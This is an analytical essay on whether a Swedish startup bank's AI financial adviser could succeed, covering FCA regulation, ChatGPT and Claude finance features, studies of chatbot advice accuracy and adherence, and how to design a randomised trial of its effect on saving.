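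Legal responsibility is also hard to automate. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms' conduct in the UK, set out its expectations for AI agents on 24 November 2026. Banks remain fully responsible when another company supplies the AI, and senior managers are accountable for the models in their area, according to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026). The FCA has no power over a Swedish bank, but EU law also holds a firm responsible for investment advice that its software gives. Matters would need people who understand the model well enough to check it, handle complaints and explain its decisions to regulators.

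Mistakes may also cost more when software makes them. A human adviser who misunderstands a rule gives bad advice to one client at a time, but a model can repeat the error to every customer in a day. If Matters had 100,000 customers and owed each of them 200 kronor because of such an error, it would have to pay 20 million kronor (about $2.1 million), which is over 40% of its pre-seed round.

AI could therefore make a small bank more viable by letting it operate with fewer employees, but it is much less likely to cut costs so far that the size of the monthly fee no longer matters.

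### ChatGPT and Claude as financial advisers

Customers may not need an adviser from their bank. General AI assistants can now read bank accounts, and the companies behind them have far more users than any new bank could expect.

OpenAI opened its personal finance service to American subscribers on its Pro plan on 15 May 2026, and to those on the cheaper Plus plan on 25 June. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works. The customer logs in to their bank through Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts. ChatGPT can then access balances, transactions, investments and debts at more than 12,000 financial institutions. It cannot access full account numbers or change anything in the accounts. The customer can also add information missing from bank records, such as a loan from their parents, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations.

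OpenAI now also offers the service to Free and Go users in the United States and has added credit reports from Experian, according to its *Finances in ChatGPT*. The service went from the most expensive consumer plan to the free one within months, which is a problem for any company that hopes to charge for similar advice.

Anthropic followed on 5 November with a test version for paying subscribers in the United States. Claude can sort up to two years of transactions, compare months and point out duplicate charges or subscriptions that have gone up in price (Keverenge, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*). It connects to users' accounts through Plaid but cannot move money.

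| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | United States |
| Plans | Free, Go, Plus and Pro | Pro, Max and Ultra |
| Sees investment holdings | Yes | No |
| Can move money | No | No |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026) reports that Claude does not have access to investments. Other companies offer similar tools. According to EMARKETER's *Perplexity expands sources of personal financial data for AI analysis*, Google's Gemini can analyse spending through Google Wallet, and Perplexity connects current accounts, savings, cards and loans to its Computer tool.

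A Swede can't connect a bank account to ChatGPT or Claude through either of these services. That gives Matters some time, though probably not much. OpenAI could enter the EU through another company's account information service instead of applying for its own licence, and Plaid already has a Dutch one. Meanwhile, anyone in Stockholm can upload a bank statement to a chatbot and ask where the money went. OpenAI says more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgeting, investments and other financial matters.

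Banks have reason to worry about keeping customers' deposits but losing the relationship with them, which American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users* identifies as what is at stake. The FCA has a similar longer-term concern. It expects that by 2030 agents may be able to switch insurance providers and carry out other transactions for consumers, and that they could become "powerful gatekeepers" that influence which products people see and compare, as reported in Insurance News' *AI agents to be ‘powerful gatekeepers’*. A bank would then have to appeal to the customer's agent as well as to the customer. A low flat fee might help, because an agent can easily compare it with what the customer pays elsewhere, while a pleasant app would matter less.

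### Why an adviser might still belong to the bank

The clearest advantage is being able to act. Suppose a customer has 2,400 kronor in a current account, 10,000 in savings and a bill of 3,000 due tomorrow. ChatGPT can warn about the missing 600 kronor if the customer asks, but a customer who has forgotten the bill is unlikely to ask. An adviser inside the bank could move the 600 kronor from savings overnight if the customer had given permission in advance.

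Some outside services promise to do more than read account data. Era, a San Francisco company whose finance tool connects to Claude, says in a press release that it can turn financial goals into automated actions. Banks are not generally ready for such instructions. Two speakers at an industry conference in June 2026 warned that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer, according to *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026). A fraud system looks for signs that someone other than the customer is using the account, which is true of an outside agent even when the customer sent it.

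A bank that receives a payment order from an agent needs to know which agent sent it, which person the agent is acting for and what that person has allowed. In its account of an FCA review of AI in retail finance, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says consumers need a way to give an agent limited authority that a bank can verify and that they can take back. The firm adds that the UK has no legal definition of an agent's identity, and that companies have begun to set their own standards for particular uses, which may be incompatible. Some customers hand over their passwords instead, which is dangerous, and Bank of America has warned its customers against doing this with AI assistants.

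Matters would avoid much of this trouble with its own adviser, because the bank would know which software was sending the instruction and could set limits itself. It could, for example, let the adviser move up to 1,000 kronor between a customer's own accounts but never pay anyone new. It would still have to stop people from tricking the model into misusing those powers.

The argument from data is limited because a bank has an advantage only for the accounts it holds. It sees a card payment on those accounts the moment it happens and knows which bills it is about to pay, whereas an outside assistant depends on what the bank shares and how often the connection updates. But a Matters customer with a mortgage at SEB and savings at a niche bank would get a fuller picture from an app connected to all three. Matters could also read accounts at other banks, but then its data would be much like that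 of other connected apps.

The bank has a clearer advantage in accountability. OpenAI says ChatGPT does not replace professional financial advice, and Anthropic tells users to verify important figures. A customer who follows a bad suggestion from either company's AI will probably bear the loss. If a bank's own adviser moves money without permission, the customer knows whom to complain to and a supervisor can intervene. This difference could shrink, because Stan reports that the FCA has warned technology companies they may need its authorisation once their agents start transactions, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, whatever the companies call themselves.

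Who pays the adviser is also important. Anthropic says its service contains no sponsored recommendations. OpenAI, working with the financial software company Intuit, plans to let users go from a credit card recommendation to an application inside ChatGPT. It has not said whether anyone would earn a commission, but loan brokers such as Sambla earned theirs at the same step. If commissions did spread to the general assistants, a bank paid only by its subscribers would have a good argument against them.

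Demand for an AI adviser that can act for customers seems real but limited. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the FCA's *The Mills Review* found that one in five UK adults were already open to AI making decisions, and that £300 billion sat in British accounts that paid little interest. An agent could move that money elsewhere if the customer agreed. Three established banks, NatWest, Lloyds and Starling, told Reuters that they were preparing customer trials of AI agents (*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025).

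Matters may therefore have the advantage of a bank-owned adviser for only a short time. A full bank licence could easily take until 2028. If the FCA is roughly right about 2030, and Swedish banks open up at about the same pace, outside agents could be moving money in ordinary Swedish accounts within two years of Matters opening its own.

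## Can an AI adviser get people to spend less and save more?

According to Tech.eu, Matters' service aims to help people manage their spending, increase their savings and improve their financial wellbeing. A bank statement can show whether someone spends less or saves more, but financial wellbeing is harder to observe and can get worse while savings grow.

### What financial wellbeing means

Financial wellbeing is how well a person can meet their costs and absorb shocks, and how much they feel in control of their money. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, because account balances leave out too much. Having 30,000 kronor is comfortable for a student with cheap rent but worrying for a parent who expects to lose their job.

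The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a widely used questionnaire in *Measuring Financial Well-Being* (2015). People say how well the first six of these statements describe them, and how often the last four are true (the wording here is a paraphrase):

1. I could cope with a large unexpected expense.
2. I am securing my financial future.
3. Because of my finances, I will never have the things I want.
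4. The way I manage my money lets me enjoy life.
5. I am only just getting by.
6. I worry that my money won't last.
7. Buying someone a gift would strain my finances that month.
8. I have money left at the end of the month.
9. I am behind with my finances.
10. My finances control my life.

Each answer earns 0 to 4 points, with more for answers that indicate greater wellbeing, so "never" earns 4 points on being behind and 0 on having money left. A table converts the total into a score out of 100, with separate columns for people aged 62 or over and for answers given to an interviewer. The average American adult scored 54, according to the CFPB's *Financial Well-Being in America* (2017).

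The score depends on how people see themselves. An adviser could raise it just by reassuring customers, or lower it for a while by pointing out a real shortfall in someone's pension. A fair test of Matters would therefore need customers' account data as well as the questionnaire.

It would also need to count debts. Suppose a customer owes 10,000 kronor on a credit card at 18% interest and has 10,000 kronor in savings at 2%. The savings earn 200 kronor a year and the debt costs 1,800, so paying off the card would leave the customer 1,600 kronor a year better off. An app that praised the customer for keeping the savings would encourage an expensive mistake. But using all the savings to repay the debt could also be a mistake if an unexpected expense, such as a broken washing machine, meant borrowing again at a worse rate.

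Matters has not said how it would measure wellbeing. If it counted only the money in its own savings accounts, it would miss its customers' card debt.

### How an AI adviser works

Matters has published nothing about the design of its adviser, but any software that does this job has to go through roughly the same five stages. Suppose it is the 10th of the month, payday is the 25th, and a customer has 11,000 kronor in their current account.

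1. The adviser reads the customer's transactions and balances. The typical error is a missing account. If the customer also has a credit card at another bank and has not connected it, the adviser will think they have more to spare than they do.
2. It sorts the transactions into categories such as food, rent and income. Bank records often show who received the money without showing why. A Swish payment to a friend could be a gift or half the rent, and a transfer to the customer's own savings can look like spending.
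3. It forecasts the balance. The customer has 2,000 kronor of bills left this month and normally spends 250 kronor a day, or 3,750 before payday, which should leave 5,250. The typical error is to overlook a rare expense, such as car insurance of 3,600 kronor that the customer pays once a year.
4. It suggests a step, here moving 2,000 kronor to savings. Even with a perfect forecast, the suggestion can be wrong for this person, for example because they have the card debt described above.
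5. It carries out the step, if the customer has allowed it to. It could send the money twice, choose the wrong account or act on permission that the customer thought they had withdrawn.

In this example, the customer would have 3,250 kronor left after the transfer, but the forgotten insurance payment would overdraw the account by 350 kronor, leaving the customer worse off than without the advice.

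Small errors add up over the five stages. If each stage were right 98% of the time and the errors were independent, about one suggestion in ten would contain a mistake. Many would be harmless, like labelling a restaurant meal as groceries. Mistakes matter most in the last stage, which is a good reason to let conventional software with fixed limits make the transfer, as Ryt Bank does.

A language model may also be the wrong tool for the forecast. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on predicting what American households would do, given their past behaviour, demographics and the state of the economy. The 32 tasks came from six household surveys and covered topics such as consumption, income and housing. Gradient-boosted trees, a much older statistical method that combines many simple decision rules, predicted best on most tasks. The leading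 commercial language models came close, but language models also predicted systematically too high on some tasks and too low on others.

Forecasting a bank balance two weeks ahead differs from predicting survey answers, and a bank would have far more detailed data. Still, a sensible design would leave the arithmetic to a statistical model and use the language model to explain the result. Huang and colleagues also found that a small open-weight model matched the commercial ones once they trained it further on the task and combined 16 of its predictions for each household. A company with little money could use the same approach.

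### Whether the advice is correct

Which?, a British consumer group, has tested ordinary chatbots on money questions twice. In September 2025 it asked six AI tools 40 questions each about money, law, health and consumer rights (*ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*). The overall scores therefore do not measure financial advice alone. In 2026 Which? asked the free versions of five tools 15 questions, all about personal finance, and its experts marked each answer for accuracy and four other qualities.

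| Tool | Overall score 2025, all subjects | Overall score 2026, money only | Accuracy 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 55% | Not tested | Not tested |

Both the questions and the marking criteria had changed by 2026, so that year's lower scores don't show that the tools got worse. ChatGPT's accuracy of 58% is its share of the available marks. An answer could lose marks for one outdated figure, so the score doesn't mean that 42% of the answers were wrong.

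In 2025 the researchers asked how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance, though the limit on payments into these tax-free accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to exceed the limit. In 2026 ChatGPT recommended a savings product that did not exist, Copilot quoted wrong savings rates, and none of the other three tools identified the best rates. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews also gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024.

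The tools did much better on stable facts, such as how much the state pension pays or how to clear a debt. They did worst on current prices, which matters because moving savings to a better rate is probably the most valuable single step for many Swedish customers. Matters could avoid much of this problem by giving its adviser a checked, up-to-date list of savings accounts instead of letting it search the web. Such a list would not help with a question that contains a false assumption, like the one about the ISA.

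The technology companies objected to the 2026 test. Google pointed out that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI said its own tests with web search on gave different results. Josh Wilson, who ran the investigation, accepted that the answers vary, but he told Rowe in *Can AI replace financial advice?* that the potential for harm would be enormous even if only one user in ten or twenty received such bad answers. The sample is too small to rank the tools, but a bank that advised thousands of customers would need to worry about errors far rarer than one in twenty.

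The models have also changed, so some of these errors have probably disappeared. OpenAI named GPT-5 as its default model in its response to the 2025 test, mentioned GPT-5.5 in its 2026 response, and has released stronger models since.

#### A lifetime of following ChatGPT's advice

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, looked at the quality of the overall advice instead of individual facts. In it, 952 American adults described their finances to an AI adviser in their own words, then asked it how much to spend and how to invest. The researchers used these messages to simulate 1,000 people from age 22 until death. For each year of a simulated person's life, the software took a message from a participant of similar age, income and employment status, replaced the figures with the simulated person's, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model turned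 the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then added pay rises, job losses and market returns.

Almost everyone who followed the advice had saved more than $10,000 by age 30, while many of the real respondents had saved little at any age. The advice also led nearly everyone to invest in broad stock market funds, hold few individual shares or cryptocurrencies, and reduce the proportion they held in stocks after about age 45. All of this is close to what economists recommend. GPT-5.2 did not simply approve of what people were already doing, a reasonable worry with a chatbot designed to please.

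GPT-5.2 did worse when circumstances changed. In the standard economic theory of saving, people save in good years to maintain their standard of living in bad ones. But GPT-5.2 told people who lost their jobs to cut their spending sharply, even if they had enough savings to avoid it. It also told retired people to spend too little, and it often relied on rules of thumb and round numbers. A customer who followed such advice might end up with more money but cut back more than necessary while unemployed.

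Saving more isn't always the right aim. One 25-year-old respondent wrote that they managed money well but struggled to justify spending any, and wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings. Given this message in the simulation, GPT-5.2 suggested moving $300 to $600 a month into a separate account for fun. That is good advice for this person, but Matters would count it as a failure if it judged its adviser only by how much customers saved.

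The advice depended on who was asking. Average wealth at 60 was about 5% higher when the simulation used only messages from men, or only those from people who scored well on financial knowledge. To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues took messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and added a phrase such as "I am a man". About two-thirds of the gender difference in recommended stock market funds came from differences in what men and women wrote, and the rest came from the model recommending more stocks when the same message identified the writer as a man.

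Part of the difficulty is that people tell a chatbot very little. Their descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words, and only a third mentioned a dollar amount. When the researchers wrote a more structured message with complete figures and an instruction to plan over a lifetime, the advice relied less on rules of thumb and kept spending steadier. A bank's adviser would already have most of those figures, so it could probably give better advice with the same model. This is a fairly strong argument for Matters' approach, although an assistant connected to the customer's accounts would have the same advantage.

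The main results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, so they don't depend on one model. But the study is a simulation in which everyone follows the advice every year, which real customers don't do.

### Whether people follow it

Many people say they trust AI with their money. Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?* cites a Lloyds Bank study in which 53% of UK adults used AI tools to help with their savings. In Which?'s 2025 survey of 4,189 adults, about half used AI to search for information, and 47% of those trusted the results to a great or reasonable extent. One respondent in six relied on AI for financial advice. *How banks can stay ahead on financial advice in the AI era* (Ni, 2026) reports survey data showing that American consumers trust outside AI tools nearly as much as their own bank.

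Such surveys don't show what people do after reading an answer, and neither do experiments that ask people to rate advice. The 285 American participants in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) said whether they would trust and rely on what they read, which is only an intention.

Choi, Kim and colleagues came closer to observing behaviour in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026). They asked 400 South Korean employees who manage their own workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Each participant then saw either a cautious, widely spread portfolio or a riskier, more concentrated one, both recommended by an AI, and could revise their own allocation. The recommendations were assigned at random, so any systematic difference between the groups' final portfolios came from the advice.

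On a scale where the cautious recommendation was 0 and the risky one was 1, the two groups ended about 0.37 apart. The gap would have been 1 if everyone had copied the advice exactly, and about 0 if everyone had ignored it. Of all participants, 81% changed their portfolio, and nearly all of those moved towards the recommendation, but on average they went only about halfway. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

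The advice changed how much risk people took without making their portfolios detectably better. The researchers measured portfolio quality by the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return fluctuates. Participants who saw the risky advice expected higher returns but had to accept larger fluctuations.

The pension was imaginary, although participants could earn a bonus that depended on their choices. The advice came from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which were leading models when the experiment took place in spring 2024. People might be more careful with real money, or too busy to act. Still, a useful rule of thumb for Matters is that if it suggests saving 1,000 kronor more a month, customers could easily save only 400 or 500 more. Bad advice would also do less damage than in a simulation, because people would follow only part of it.

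#### Decade's early figures

The most relevant data from a real product come from Decade, an AI investment adviser in Brazil led by Vitor Olivier, former chief technology officer of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank. Decade raised $85 million from Greenoaks, Benchmark and Diffusion (Dina, 2026, *Ex-Nubank team raises $85m for AI adviser Decade*), 17 times as much as Matters has raised. It was the largest known seed round in Latin America in records going back to 2010, according to *Exejecutivos de Nubank apuesta por la IA para gestionar patrimonios en Brasil* (La República, 2026).

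Decade charges a flat fee of about $40 a month and takes no commissions. It reads customers' accounts at other institutions and keeps human advisers available for major decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Nubank Alum Launches Decade to Give Money an AI Copilot* (2026). The fee is around 380 kronor (at 9.5 kronor to the dollar), almost four times the 99 kronor assumed earlier for Matters. For someone with $10,000 invested, that is 4.8% a year, which would take most of a normal return. At $100,000 it is a more reasonable 0.48%. Decade shows that investors will back a flat-fee adviser, but its price makes sense mainly for people who already have savings.

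The chance that a customer held an asset Decade had flagged fell from about 20% to 2%. Flagged assets are presumably investments the adviser thinks the customer should not own. Taken at face value, this 90% drop is a far stronger response than in the Korean experiment.

The comparison has no control group of similar people who did not get the adviser. Suppose 200 customers hold a flagged asset when they join, and only 20 still hold it later. If 80 of 200 similar investors would have sold in the same period without the adviser, the adviser accounts for only 100 of the 180 sales. People who pay $40 a month for advice are unusually likely to have been about to reorganize their investments anyway. Customers who ignored the advice may also have cancelled and dropped out of the figures.

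The data must also be very recent. On 4 August 2026, Dina wrote that Decade had no product yet, while *Ex-Nubank CTO Launches AI Wealth Startup Decade on US$85M Seed* (Caldero, 2026) reported the same day that it was opening to the public. The usage figures appeared on 5 October, so they cover two months at most if they include only customers who joined after the opening.

Still, people who would have sold anyway probably don't account for all of such a large fall, so the figures are reasonable evidence that paying customers act on clear instructions about a specific holding. The figures don't show whether those customers ended up richer, and selling one fund is easier than spending less on food every week for a year.

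### Whether people's finances improve

There seems to be no published randomised trial yet of how an adviser built on a language model affects how much people actually save. In such a trial, chance decides who gets the service, so the groups are otherwise alike on average. Studies of older automated investment services are encouraging. Choi and colleagues cite research by Rossi and Utkus in which robo-advice, software that builds or manages a portfolio, improved diversification and risk-adjusted returns, with the largest gains going to people whose portfolios were least diversified. But letting software manage a portfolio requires much less of people than changing how they spend.

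Field experiments with simpler tools are a better guide to what to expect for everyday money. For *Getting to the Top of Mind* (2016), Karlan, McConnell and colleagues worked with banks in Bolivia, Peru and the Philippines that sent reminders to randomly chosen customers with new savings accounts. The reminders increased the amount saved at the bank by about 6%. For a Swede who puts aside 3,000 kronor a month, that would be another 180 kronor. Habits and incomes in those countries differ greatly from Sweden's, so the figure is only a starting point.

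Savings goals also seem to help. *Goal Setting and Saving in the FinTech Era* (Gargano and Rossi, 2024) studied an Italian saving app that let randomly chosen users try a goal-setting feature. These users saved more without saving less elsewhere, and the feature helped people who had previously saved little.

Alerts can reduce bank fees. In experiments by Grubb, Kelly and colleagues, reported in *Sending Out an SMS* (2025), British banks automatically enrolled customers in text alerts about their overdrafts. Charges for unarranged overdrafts and unpaid items fell by 17% to 19%, and charges for arranged overdrafts by 4% to 8%. The Capco Journal's summary of the work describes text messages as a promising way to curb unnecessary overdraft fees without restricting access to credit.

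These effects are real but small compared with a monthly subscription. A customer who pays 100 kronor a month in avoidable fees would save 17 to 19 kronor if Matters' adviser did as well as the text messages. To cover a 99-kronor subscription, that customer would need to gain about 80 kronor more elsewhere.

An adviser that can move money should do better than one that only sends messages. Grubb and colleagues found that customers could have avoided more than half of their overdrafts by using cheaper funds available in their savings or on a credit card. Alerts achieved less than half of that possible saving. Someone who is at work when the message arrives, or who reads it and forgets, still pays the charge. Software with permission to make the transfer would prevent many of these charges. But it would need a reliable forecast, or it would cause overdrafts of its own.

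Moving existing savings to an account that pays more interest could be worth more than any of this. In the earlier example, a saver with 200,000 kronor could gain 3,000 kronor a year, or 250 kronor a month, by making one decision rather than keeping up months of discipline. But the customer could then cancel the subscription and keep the extra interest.

Such gains differ from extra saving, though the two are easy to confuse. A customer who earns 250 kronor more in interest is 250 kronor richer, but one who saves 250 kronor more by eating out less has the same income and has given up meals out, so the benefit is smaller than 250 kronor and hard to measure. The subscription fee still counts in full as a cost. When Matters reports how much its customers save, it should therefore separate the money it earned or recovered for them from the spending they cut.

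### A trial that would test Matters' promise

Matters could test its adviser fairly by choosing at random which new customers receive it straight away and which receive it a year later. Both groups should have the same account, price and cashback, so that only the adviser differs. The trial would need to last a full year to include Christmas, summer holidays and annual bills, and to allow the novelty to wear off. Matters should publish in advance what it will measure, so that it can't try twenty measures and announce only the one that happened to improve.

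The number of participants depends on how much saving varies from person to person. Some people put aside 8,000 kronor a month and others go into debt to repair a car. Suppose the standard deviation, the usual measure of this variation, is 4,000 kronor a month and the adviser raises average saving by 200 kronor. Statisticians use a simple rule for the number of people needed in each group:

**n = 16 × (standard deviation / effect)²**

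Here that gives 16 × (4,000 / 200)² = 16 × 400 = 6,400 people per group, or 12,800 altogether.

The rule follows from the conventions that a trial should have only a 5% chance of finding a difference when the adviser has no effect, and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. To meet both, the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical difference between the two groups' averages due to chance alone. With n people in each group, the standard error is 4,000 × √(2/n). Setting 200 equal to 2.8 times this and solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × (4,000 / 200)². The 16 in the rule is 2 × 2.8², or 15.7, rounded up.

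With 6,400 people in each group, the standard error is about 71 kronor, so an effect of 200 kronor can be distinguished from chance. With 500 in each group, it is about 253 kronor, so an adviser with no effect could easily appear to raise saving by 250 kronor a month, and one that works could appear to reduce it.

| Effect on monthly saving | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 400 kronor | 1,600 | 3,200 |
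| 200 kronor | 6,400 | 12,800 |
| 100 kronor | 25,600 | 51,200 |

A trial needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. Some customers will never open the adviser, so the average effect will be smaller than the effect on those who use it. If the adviser raises saving by 200 kronor among users, but only half the group use it, the average effect is 100 kronor and the trial needs 25,600 people per group. Counting only active users would not solve this, since people who use a financial adviser probably save more to begin with. Matters would have to compare everyone who was offered the adviser, including those who cancelled, with everyone who was not.

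Using data from before the trial can reduce the number of people it needs. If people's saving in the previous year has a correlation of 0.7 with their saving during the trial, adjusting for it cuts the required group from 6,400 to about 3,300. Matters could get that history by asking customers to connect their old accounts when they join.

It would need those accounts anyway, because the trial has to measure saving across all of a customer's accounts. Suppose the adviser persuades a customer to send Matters the 2,000 kronor a month they had been saving at SEB. The balance at Matters grows, but the customer saves the same amount as before. Or the customer might save 2,000 kronor more and let their credit card debt grow by the same amount. The experiments in Bolivia, Peru and the Philippines have this weakness, since their 6% figure covers only savings at the bank that sent the reminders.

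The right measure of saving is the change in all deposits and investments minus the change in all debts, excluding market gains and losses. Participants should connect their accounts before Matters assigns them to a group. If they connected them afterwards, those with the adviser would have more reason to add a forgotten savings account, and money they already had would look like new savings.

Participants should also answer the CFPB's ten questions at the start and end. Assuming scores have a standard deviation of 14 points, 6,400 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.7 points. The questionnaire could reveal problems that don't appear in the account data, such as customers saving 200 kronor more a month but worrying about money more than before. Matters would need a Swedish translation that works as well as the original.

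A trial of 12,800 people would be difficult for a company with 14 employees. Under the earlier assumptions, Matters would need roughly 18,000 customers just to pay its present team, so it could not run the full trial for some time. It could begin with avoidable fees, which are easier to count and which automatic transfers might greatly reduce. With 1,600 people per group, it could also test whether the adviser raises saving by 400 kronor a month. That is twice what the experiments with reminders suggest, but perhaps possible for software that moves the money itself.
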